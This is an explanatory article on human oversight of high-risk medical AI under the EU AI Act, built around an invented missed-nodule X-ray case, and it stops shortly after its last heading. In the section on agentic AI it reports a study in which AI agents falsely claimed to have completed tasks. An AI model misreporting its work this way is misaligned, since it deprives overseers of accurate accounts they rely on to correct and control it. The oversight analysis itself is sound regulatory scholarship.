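# Human oversight of high-risk medical AI: what it requires, who designs the safeguards and whether it works

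## What is human oversight of medical AI, and who is involved?

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person monitors an AI system used in patient care and can correct, overrule or stop it. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and places its strictest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". Anyone who develops such a system for the market must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. According to *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

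### One X-ray and the parties around it

In an invented but ordinary case, a man of sixty with a cough has a chest X-ray at a public hospital. Software marks the X-ray "normal". A radiologist with many more to read opens it, sees the label, agrees with it and signs the report. But the X-ray shows a nodule, a small round spot in the lung that is usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. Nobody follows it up, and nine months later a scan shows that it has grown.

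The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". It could have tested the software on small nodules and nodules partly hidden behind the heart or a rib. It could have warned in the instructions that the software tends to miss these, or replaced the word "normal" with something less definitive.

The hospital is the "deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority. It could have arranged for radiologists to read each film before the label appears, given them enough time to do so, and had a colleague re-read some of the "normal" films every month. Fimea, the Finnish agency that regulates medical devices, summarises the deployer's main duties as using the system according to its instructions and purpose, monitoring it, and reporting irregularities. Its list of the manufacturer's duties is several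 times longer and includes human oversight. The manufacturer therefore starts with most of the work, though how the two share the design of the safeguards is a separate question.

The radiologist is the overseer, the person assigned to check the AI's output. Looking slowly at the film before seeing the AI's label, or trusting the label a little less, might have been enough.

The patient could do very little. He never saw the label and may not have known that software was involved. At most, he could have come back when the cough did not go away. *Recital 13* in the European Commission's edition of the Act acknowledges people in his position in a single sentence, which states that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

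A notified body and a regulator are also involved, though less directly. A notified body is an independent organisation that assesses a device before it may go on sale in the EU. It could have asked the manufacturer for evidence that radiologists catch the software's misses, as well as evidence that the software is accurate on its own. The regulator, a national authority such as Fimea, supervises devices once they are on the market. If hospitals had reported similar misses, it could have pressed the manufacturer for a correction, though probably too late for this patient.

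### Why the hospital is the deployer and the employed doctor usually is not

Under the legal definition, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces it, a deployer is an individual, company or public body that uses the system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A radiologist who owns a practice and buys the software for it is therefore a deployer. When a radiologist is employed by a hospital, the hospital chooses the product, signs the contract, connects the software to the image archive and writes the protocol for its use. The radiologist works with it on the hospital's authority and usually has no power to replace it.

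The wording of Article 14 supports this reading. The manufacturer must supply the system to "the deployer" so that the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" can do their job. If deployer and overseer were normally the same person, the drafters would have had no reason to mention both. The law firm Covington reports that the Commission also relies on authority in its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. There, the Commission does not count online platforms as deployers when they merely pass on AI-generated content, because they exercise no authority over the system that made it. Neither text deals specifically with employed doctors, so this reading remains an interpretation, though a plausible one.

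Under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue, a "user" is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, under official EU guidance, this user should not be equated with the AI Act's deployer. In the X-ray case, the radiologist is a user under the MDR and an overseer under the AI Act, while the hospital has the deployer's duties. That seems sensible, since the hospital controls the staffing and the reading time.

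### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment under the same law before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR, as well as laws on machinery, lifts and toys. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer demonstrates that its product meets the legal requirements. For medical devices, "third-party" means that a notified body takes part.

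So the AI Act contains no separate test of danger for medical AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the Act builds on the risk classification already in each sector's own law. MDCG (2025), which coordinates Europe's national device authorities, applied the two conditions to medical devices in a set of answers to common questions.

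The chest X-ray software meets both conditions for a high-risk AI system. It is itself a medical device because its manufacturer sells it to help detect disease, and the law firm Taylor Wessing counts diagnostic imaging software among the products that need a notified body under the device rules. AI can also qualify as a safety component of a larger product. Another law firm, King & Spalding, gives the example of the AI that powers an insulin pump.

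Suppose the hospital's own engineers had written the same X-ray software for use on the hospital's own patients, under the MDR's exemption for in-house devices. According to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge*, in-house devices are not high-risk under this route. Neither are the simplest devices in Class I, the MDR's lowest risk class, whose manufacturers certify them without outside help. The radiologist would see the same label on the same film, but the software would not be high-risk under this route because no notified body has to assess it. The AI Act's class therefore doesn't always match the danger to the patient, which is less surprising given that Annex I is a list of product laws.

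Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states for it. The European Commission interprets this purpose by considering the instructions, sales material and technical documents together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a manufacturer whose examples and advertising promote them.

"High-risk" in this sense is also separate from a device's risk class under the MDR or IVDR. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not change that class. A moderate-risk device stays moderate-risk, but its manufacturer takes on extra duties, which for medical devices apply from August 2028.

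In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only for user assistance, convenience, efficiency and similar functions unrelated to safety. A manufacturer probably could not avoid the rules by presenting a diagnostic aid as "user assistance", because the exclusion concerns components and the X-ray software is a device in its own right. Even a component still qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, according to the amended Article 6, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's draft counts false negatives among such failures, which would include an overlooked nodule.

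Some medical software is classed as high-risk by a different route, Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI. Most of these are far from medicine, such as hiring and border control, but the list includes triage systems for emergency patients, which help decide who needs care first, and systems that public authorities use to judge whether a person is eligible for healthcare services. A product can fall under both annexes, in which case its manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the device law.

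### A doctor's signature does not change the class

Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", the European Commission wrote in draft guidelines that it published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). Manufacturers often describe their products as decision support and stress that a clinician always has the last word, but this does not put the products in a lower class. The Commission reasoned that the class depends on what the system is for, which a person at the end of the process does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight lowered a system's class, a system that met the requirement would become exempt from it.

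A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a later assessment, or improves the result of work that a person has already finished. What the human does may serve as evidence that the system's task is this limited, but the manufacturer cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. A listed system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk class. An emergency triage system that ranks patients would presumably stay there too, even if a nurse had to confirm every ranking, because the ranking would still shape the decision.

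The law firm Arthur Cox summarised this under the heading "Human involvement does not remove high-risk status". The summary is fair, but the Commission's passage covers only the uses in Annex III, and its chapter on regulated products has no equivalent, so the X-ray software's classification has to be judged from Article 6(1) itself. Neither of its two conditions refers to what a human does with the output, and the exemption for modest tasks is available only under Annex III. The same conclusion therefore holds, if anything more firmly. As long as the software is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, the radiologist's signature does not change its classification.

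The guidelines are still a draft. According to DLA Piper (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have come out by early December. The draft also predates the July amendment to the Act, so its chapter on safety components will need at least some revision. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

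### Three places to put the person

"Human oversight" covers very different arrangements. In the X-ray case, a person approves each output, and no report leaves the department until a radiologist has signed it. Engineers often call this having a human "in the loop". This arrangement offers the best chance of catching the nodule in time, because a qualified person has the film open before anyone relies on the result. It is also the most expensive, since the hospital saves only the time the software takes off each reading, and this creates constant pressure to sign quickly.

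In other cases, a person monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes has to work roughly this way, because nobody could approve each adjustment through the night. The overseer needs alarms and a safe way to stop the device. Suppose the hospital let the X-ray software issue "normal" reports by itself while a radiologist watched a dashboard. The radiologist might well suspect a fault if the share of normal films jumped from 60% to 80% within a week, but a single overlooked nodule would not show up on the dashboard.

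The remaining option is for a person to check all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect. If the hospital re-reads a random 5% of its "normal" films each month, this patient's film will probably not be among them, and even if it is, the correction may come weeks late. Such a review protects few individual patients, but it lets the hospital estimate how often the software misses something. Signed reports cannot provide that estimate, because a signature does not record what a more careful look would have found.

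The AI Act prescribes none of these arrangements for medicine. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the abilities that Article 14 lists for the overseer, such as monitoring, overriding and stopping the system, are compatible with all three. The European Commission's text of Article 14 includes a fixed arrangement only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Under the Act, one radiologist is enough for a chest X-ray. Hospitals can also combine the arrangements, or shift between them without deciding to. For example, a radiologist who is supposed to approve each output but has only ten seconds per film is doing something closer to monitoring.

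### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is the weak point in all of these arrangements. It can lead an overseer to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

Missing the nodule is best understood as an error of omission, because the software did not flag it and the radiologist did not find it unaided. If the software had circled a harmless shadow and the radiologist had ordered an unnecessary scan because of it, that would have been an error of commission. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the software's "normal" result was also an output, and the radiologist acted on it.

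The signed report also does not prove that automation bias played a part, because radiologists miss nodules when they read films without software too. To attribute the miss to the label, we would need to know what the same radiologist would have written without it, and we cannot learn that from a single case.

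## What must an overseer be able to do?

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. Device law does not help, because the MDR has no human oversight requirement of its own, as Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out. The best clue is in Article 14(2), which says the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the two paragraphs together as a minimum threshold that an oversight measure must be able to reduce the risk. On that reading, a radiologist's sign-off on a chest X-ray report can count as effective oversight only if the radiologist's involvement makes a missed nodule less likely.

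The aim also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Suppose a manufacturer sells the X-ray software as a second opinion, but busy radiologists open only the films it flags. This is foreseeable to anyone who has worked in a radiology department, so the oversight measures have to account for it.

Oversight is also not supposed to make up for poor design. MDCG treats it as a form of risk control, and device manufacturers must apply risk controls in a fixed order. They make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information. If the software misses nodules behind the heart because its training data contained too few of them, the manufacturer should first find more films that show them, and only as a last step use the manual to tell radiologists to look carefully behind the heart.

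### The five abilities, applied to a chest X-ray

Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, lettered (a) to (e) in the European Commission's text. All five are easy to satisfy on paper. The manufacturer may build the means for each or leave some to the hospital.

Under (a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. For the X-ray software, that means knowing which nodules it tends to miss and on which kinds of film. A manual that reports 94% accuracy would satisfy the wording, but a radiologist still wouldn't know where the software is likely to fail. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from myeloma, a blood cancer. The plasma cells that decide the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a bone marrow sample,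 so a model can score well overall by recognising the other cells and still do badly on the plasma cells. Monitoring is even harder for one person, because a radiologist who reads forty films a day is unlikely to notice that the software has become slightly worse since last month's update. Somebody has to compare results across the whole department.

Ability (b) is to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak requirement because people can know about a bias and still have it. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" would satisfy it, even though overseers would soon stop noticing the banner. Sterz and colleagues think the item is out of place because the list omits hindsight bias, overconfidence and exhaustion, which also affect overseers. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends a measure that better serves the purpose. The manufacturer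 would supply a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the hospital would use it for training and for testing before launch, but never on real patients. For example, radiologists might read old films in which a few with known nodules are labelled "normal", and the department would learn who catches the errors. Experiments are needed to show how well such exercises work.

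To interpret the output correctly, as (c) requires, the radiologist has to know what "normal" means. It could mean that the film shows no disease, or only that none of the fourteen findings the software looks for scored above a threshold. In the second case, a film showing a broken rib might come back as "normal" if fractures are not among the fourteen. A label alone also doesn't show how close the call was. Gitau describes a cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. If the software shows only the likelier answer, the pathologist doesn't learn that the model rated the other almost as likely. Percentages help only when they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

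A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result, would count as an interpretation tool under (c). But it may show nothing useful on a film that the software has wrongly called normal. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input. If the software analysed last year's film by mistake, a radiologist who understood the output perfectly could still be misled.

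Ability (d) is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The radiologist can always override the software by writing a different report, but will probably do so less often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a drop-down menu, a written justification and a phone call. Gitau therefore recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy. "Reverse" implies that someone can act after the report has gone out, by recalling it from the family doctor and contacting the patient.

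Finally, (e) requires that the overseer can intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", using a stop button or a similar procedure. A stop button would not help the man with the nodule, because the radiologist has signed the report before anyone has a reason to press it. It is useful against faults that affect many patients at once, such as an update that makes the software label every film from one scanner "normal". The head of the department then needs to switch the software off the same day, without waiting for the manufacturer. A safe state here would mean that unread films return to the ordinary queue and that labels from the faulty period are removed or carry a warning. However, a button that stopped new analyses but left the old labels in place would arguably satisfy the wording of (e).

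### A pump that acts at once, and films that nobody opens

In one of AESIA's worked examples, an insulin pump system proposes a dose, and the patient administers it only after a doctor has validated or adjusted it. The agency says this kind of approval is usually the right level of oversight for high-risk uses. But approval cannot work for a pump that changes the dose within seconds, because waiting for it would put the patient at risk.

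For such a pump, limits set beforehand matter much more than the ability to override a single output. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". An example would be an hourly insulin limit that the software could not raise, however high the glucose reading.

A stop button helps more with the insulin pump than with the X-ray. If a faulty sensor reads far too high and the pump keeps dosing, stopping the pump prevents the next dose but cannot remove the insulin already in the body. The pump also can't safely stay off for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. The safe state is therefore more likely to be a fixed background dose that a clinician has chosen in advance. It also needs an alarm loud enough to wake the patient, who may be the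 only person there to respond at night.

Stopping a device during surgery can be more dangerous than letting it continue. MDCG advises that the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention during critical parts of an operation if intervening would leave the patient at risk.

If the X-ray software is used for triage, issuing "normal" reports by itself while radiologists open only the films it flags, nobody checks the films it reports as normal. The hospital could still provide everything on the list, including good training, a clear definition of "normal", an override function and a stop button. But radiologists can't override reports they never see, and they would have no reason to press the stop button until something else revealed a fault.

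The hospital can re-read a sample of the "normal" films, but a small sample will often include none that the tool got wrong. Suppose the tool closes 1,000 films a month and five of them show a nodule. If radiologists re-read a random 5% and miss nothing themselves, their chance of finding at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If an update doubles the misses to ten, the chance rises to only about 40%, so in most months the radiologists would still find none.

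A larger sample would help, as would one that concentrates on the films the software found difficult. Sterz and colleagues describe a more systematic approach, in which the software gives a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the correct one. A person decides whenever the set contains more than one answer. A radiologist would then see the doubtful films, but films for which the only answer was "normal" would still be closed without a radiologist seeing them, and some of those answers would be wrong.

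### Four conditions for effective oversight

A hospital could buy software that supports all five abilities and then give its radiologists ten seconds per film. Sterz and colleagues start from the person instead. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the outcome;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation;
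- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

People can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, they know about the danger and the action, they are able to act, and they want to.

In a hospital, causal power depends mostly on authority. The radiologist's report has to replace the software's label everywhere, including in the booking system that arranges follow-up scans. If the booking system still uses the label, the radiologist has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that seems to influence the outcome but does not. A junior doctor who is allowed to flag a disagreement but not to change the result is in a similar position, unless someone senior reads the flags in time.

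Epistemic access requires time and information. A radiologist with 120 films to read in two hours has one minute to read each one and type the report. The radiologist also needs the original image at full resolution, earlier films and the patient's record. A spot that looked the same five years ago is probably harmless, while a new one in a heavy smoker needs attention, and the software's label may not distinguish between them.

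This account treats competence as underlying the other conditions rather than as a separate one. Someone who cannot recognise a small nodule gains little from more time or a sharper image. Gitau worries that AI may gradually weaken this skill. As software takes over routine bone marrow samples, pathologists see less of the full range of cells and may become worse at recognising the software's mistakes. If that is right, hospitals need to have staff read some cases without the software, even where it is faster.

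Self-control depends on attention and state of mind. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind will wander. Reading the last of two hundred mostly normal films at the end of a night shift is probably similar. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy. A hospital that wants alert overseers therefore has to consider rotas and breaks as well as software.

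The main clinical requirement for fitting intentions is that nobody is penalized for disagreeing with the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let a wrong output stand if they have to file a report after every override and doubt that they can justify the override. Less obvious penalties could have the same effect, such as a ranking of radiologists by films read per hour, or a manager who asks about every disagreement but never about an agreement. In a badly designed job, some people may also override correct outputs just to feel needed.

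Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14(4) at least partly covers the other three conditions but contains little that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the Act regulates people's conduct rather than their motives. That is understandable in a product law, but it means that only the hospital can address overseers' intentions.

Power and knowledge also seem to be connected. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The experiment was not about clinicians, and these results concern how people felt, not how many errors they caught. But a radiologist whose corrections never change anything might eventually stop looking closely.

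The four conditions are a definition, not evidence that an overseer who meets them will catch errors. They are also somewhat circular. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule did not know about the danger, so one can attribute any miss to insufficient epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues reasonably defend words like "sufficient" because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. But that wording makes the conditions more useful as questions for a hospital to ask before it uses the software than as a way to establish afterwards what went wrong.

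### How much oversight is enough?

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". Risk includes how serious an error would be and whether anyone could correct it in time. Autonomy concerns how much the system does before a person checks its work, so software that sends reports by itself needs stronger safeguards than software that suggests a label to a radiologist. Context varies because the same product may be used in a university hospital where colleagues discuss difficult films every day, or in a small clinic where one doctor reads them alone.

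Under Article 14(4), the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system has to support all of them in full. Otherwise, the fast insulin pump could hardly comply. But proportionality can also increase what a manufacturer has to do. According to AESIA, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks must be. A manufacturer that rules out having a person approve each dose as impractical therefore still needs other safeguards, such as the dose ceiling and the alarm. Sterz and colleagues note that, because of this flexibility, nobody can say in advance exactly which measures a given system needs, and courts may eventually have to decide.

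The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *Recital 73* justifies this by the serious consequences of an incorrect match, but also limits the burden. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and recording their separate checks in the system's logs can be enough.

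Severity alone does not explain why medicine has no such rule, since an overlooked cancer is surely no less serious than a false match. One possible reason is that medicine already has customs for second opinions. In many European breast-screening programmes, for example, two radiologists read each mammogram. A second reader for every medical AI output would also be expensive, and for the fast pump it would be impossible.

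A direct copy of the biometric rule would not have helped the man with the nodule. The two-person check applies when a system reports a match, so the closest medical equivalent would be a second check of positive findings, and the X-ray software reported none. To guard against misses, the manufacturer would have to specify a second reader for films labelled "normal", which Article 14(3) permits but does not expressly require.

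### Agents that carry out many steps

All of this assumes there is an output to check, such as a label or a dose. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through many steps, using other software. Suppose the hospital introduces one to manage follow-up after chest X-rays. It reads the signed reports, books scans, writes to patients and moves appointments when the scanner is full.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people cannot oversee an AI agent output by output. There is little point in using an agent if a person has to approve every step, but if people only review overall patterns, the harm may be done before a pattern becomes visible. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable, but over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision.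 In the hospital, each postponed scan might likewise be reasonable, while patients who need an interpreter end up waiting longest, which nobody would find by checking a single booking.

The usual emergency measures may not work well either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic shutdown, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible, such as sending a patient a letter that wrongly gives the all-clear. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14(4) for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. This criticism seems largely right for agents, though the insulin pump shows that the problem is not entirely new.

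Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person in charge writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it must consider when the rules give no clear answer, and when it must hand over to a human. For the follow-up agent, the purpose might be that every patient with a nodule gets a scan within the recommended interval. The agent could book and move appointments but never cancel one or alter a report. It would have to consider that patients who are hard to reach should not wait longer than others, and it would hand over to a nurse if a patient reported coughing up blood or if it was about to postpone the same scan twice.

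After a period of use, the person reviews what the agent did across many cases and revises the agenda. People would still intervene while the agent is running, but mainly at the points the agenda specifies. The proposal depends on technology that lets people express the agenda as reasons with exceptions and not just a flat list of rules, compare the agent's record with the agenda, and make changes that take effect promptly.

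Baum and colleagues match these properties only to the abilities in Article 14(4) to understand, interpret, override and stop. They leave out automation bias, which seems a real weakness. A manager who reads a tidy weekly summary of an agent's work could trust it as readily as a radiologist trusts the label "normal". Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks that the state of the underlying system showed were incomplete. An inspection that relied on the agent's account would miss these false reports.

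They acknowledge other limits. An agenda and regular inspections can become a formality that satisfies an auditor but changes nothing. The work also takes a lot of time and attention, which hospitals are short of. Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents, and it would need further work to cover several people who share oversight or an institution in charge. A hospital is an institution, and its follow-up agent would serve radiologists, booking staff and referring doctors at once, so the proposal does not yet fit the medical case.

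It is also a philosophical proposal that nobody appears to have tested in a clinic. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not have the three properties to a meaningful degree, and that high-risk uses that depend on these properties should wait. They leave open whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14, because under Article 14(3) that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

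## Who has to design the safeguards, the manufacturer or the hospital?

EU law requires the manufacturer to work out two kinds of safeguard before the X-ray software goes on sale. Some are changes only the manufacturer can make, such as how the software displays its result, and others are changes only the hospital can make, such as giving a radiologist more time for each film. The hospital then carries out its share and chooses the people who do the checking.

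### What the manufacturer has to plan before the sale

Article 14(3), in the European Commission's text, describes two types of oversight measure, both identified by the manufacturer. The manufacturer builds the first type into the system "when technically feasible", while the second is "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", here the hospital. For example, the manufacturer could build in a label that stays hidden until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. The hospital could re-read "normal" films every month, but the manufacturer should already have identified this measure and estimated how many films it requires.

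The paragraph allows "either one or both" types of safeguard, which on its own would let a manufacturer build in nothing and leave everything to hospital procedures. But *Article 9* in the European Commission's edition, which covers risk management, requires the manufacturer to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. A manufacturer that could easily hide the label but only advises radiologists to look at the film first would have trouble defending that choice.

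The manufacturer gives the hospital the plan in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's edition, these must describe the oversight measures, the accuracy the hospital can expect, the circumstances that may reduce it, and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. Where relevant, they also cover performance in particular groups of patients, the kind of input the system needs and how to interpret the output.

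*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements. Four specialists in AI engineering and research sorted these by type and classed 14 of the 16 in Article 13 as documentation duties. The hospital therefore depends heavily on how well the manufacturer writes that documentation. An instruction to re-read at least 100 "normal" films a month, half of them films that scored just below the threshold, gives the hospital something it can carry out and later check. "Radiologists should exercise clinical judgement" is not really a measure, since they would do that anyway.

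AESIA's guide gives the hospital a larger part in the design. Under the guide, the hospital, as deployer, decides how much autonomy the system gets, such as whether a person approves each output or reviews it afterwards, and the manufacturer builds the mechanisms for each option. That works if the manufacturer has planned and tested both arrangements. But if the instructions for the X-ray software specify that a radiologist reads every film, the hospital can't let the software issue "normal" reports by itself and still be following them.

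### What the hospital has to do

*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition first requires the hospital to use the system according to its instructions. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The first three roughly match the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues expect of an effective overseer. Support is the vaguest of the four. The Act does not define it, but it presumably includes enough reading time and a colleague to ask about a doubtful film.

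According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves human oversight. The IAPP was discussing businesses in general, but a hospital rota that names a "responsible radiologist" is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the radiologist on duty had time to check the AI's output.

Article 26(3) protects the hospital's freedom to organise its own staff and activities when it implements the manufacturer's measures, which could conflict with its duty to follow the instructions. For example, the instructions might require at least one minute per film when the hospital's rota allows fifteen seconds. The most sensible reading, which no court has tested, is that the hospital must allow the full minute but may choose how, by hiring staff, working through the list more slowly or using the software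 on fewer films.

The hospital also has duties once the software is running. It must make sure that the input data it controls suits the software's purpose. It would breach this duty if it submitted bedside films of patients lying down when the manufacturer had specified films of patients standing. It must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that the software may endanger patients even when used correctly, it must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

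Hospitals must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. In the X-ray case, the missed nodule was discovered after nine months. A hospital that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of what the software showed and when. Six months is too short for software that looks for slow-growing cancers.

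Patients gain little directly from Article 26. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it would apply to an emergency triage system but not to the X-ray software. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, eight months before the date for medical devices.

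Article 26 doesn't require an outside body to approve a hospital's oversight arrangements before the hospital first uses the system on a patient. A notified body examines the manufacturer's plan for re-reading films, but it doesn't visit each hospital to check that staff re-read them. The hospital's part of the oversight can therefore go unexamined until something goes wrong.

### When the hospital becomes the manufacturer

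A hospital can become responsible for the manufacturer's duties, including designing the oversight. *Article 25* in the European Commission's edition lists three ways this can happen.

A hospital group might put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract can then allocate the duties differently. It might also make a substantial modification to such a system, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

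*Article 3* in the European Commission's edition defines a substantial modification as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the purpose the manufacturer had assessed. Retraining the X-ray software on the hospital's own films would probably count as a substantial modification, but moving the detection threshold within a range the manufacturer had already assessed would not.

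Changing a tool's purpose can look like ordinary configuration. In *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, Chakraborty and Setty (2026) consider software that listens to consultations and writes notes to be high-risk when it affects how people interpret or prioritise medical information, but not when it only transcribes speech word for word. A hospital that set up a dictation tool to rank referrals by urgency could therefore become a manufacturer, responsible for producing risk management, instructions and oversight measures.

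The case is harder when a hospital leaves the X-ray software untouched but stops having radiologists read the "normal" films. This completely redesigns the oversight but does not obviously change the system, and the rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before. The hospital is probably a deployer that has broken the instructions, not a new manufacturer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain that may settle the question.

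When a hospital takes over as the legal provider of a system, the company that first sold it gives up that role for that system but must still help. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 25 has specified what this help includes. Where relevant, the company must hand over technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, and it must give enough technical access for testing. This is a useful addition because a hospital cannot design a check for the software's errors without knowing where they occur. A company is exempt from the duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under that exception, the hospital with the dictation tool could get no help, though the exception does not seem to fit X-ray software that was high-risk from the start.

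A hospital that develops its own software and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer under the Act, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. But in-house devices are not high-risk through the product route, so Article 14 does not apply on that ground. The hospital therefore has a lighter legal duty to design oversight than an outside manufacturer, even though it knows both the code and the radiologists. The MDR still requires it to meet the general safety requirements for devices, and the in-house exemption ends if it passes the software to another legal entity.

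### Safeguards for the X-ray software

The division of work below applies these rules to the invented X-ray software, assuming a hospital buys it from a manufacturer and uses it as instructed. Other divisions would also be lawful. AESIA recommends the last item, a log of both the software's proposal and the person's final decision.

| Safeguard | Who designs it | Who operates it | Who checks it |
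|---|---|---|---|
| Label reading "no nodule detected" instead of "normal" | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, through the software | Notified body, before sale |
| Label hidden until the radiologist records a first opinion | Manufacturer | Hospital switches it on; radiologist uses it | Hospital, from the logs |
| List of situations in which the software tends to miss nodules | Manufacturer | Hospital teaches it to radiologists | Notified body checks the list; hospital checks that radiologists know it |
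| Minimum reading time per film | Manufacturer sets the figure; hospital plans the rota | Head of radiology | Hospital, from time stamps |
| Practice films with deliberate errors | Manufacturer builds the test mode; hospital plans the sessions | Hospital, away from real patients | Head of radiology reviews who caught the errors |
| Monthly re-reading of "normal" films | Manufacturer specifies the sample; hospital names the readers | A second radiologist | Hospital; manufacturer compares sites |
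| Override that replaces the label in every connected system | Manufacturer builds it; hospital IT staff connect it | Radiologist | Hospital, in a trial before launch |
| Stop function that returns unread films to the ordinary queue | Manufacturer builds it; hospital writes the procedure | Head of radiology | Notified body checks the function; hospital holds drills |
| Log of the software's labels and the final reports | Manufacturer | Hospital stores it | Regulator, on request |

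### Why a warning label ranks last

The MDR settled much of this division of responsibility before the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order: safe design first, then protective measures, then safety information and any training.

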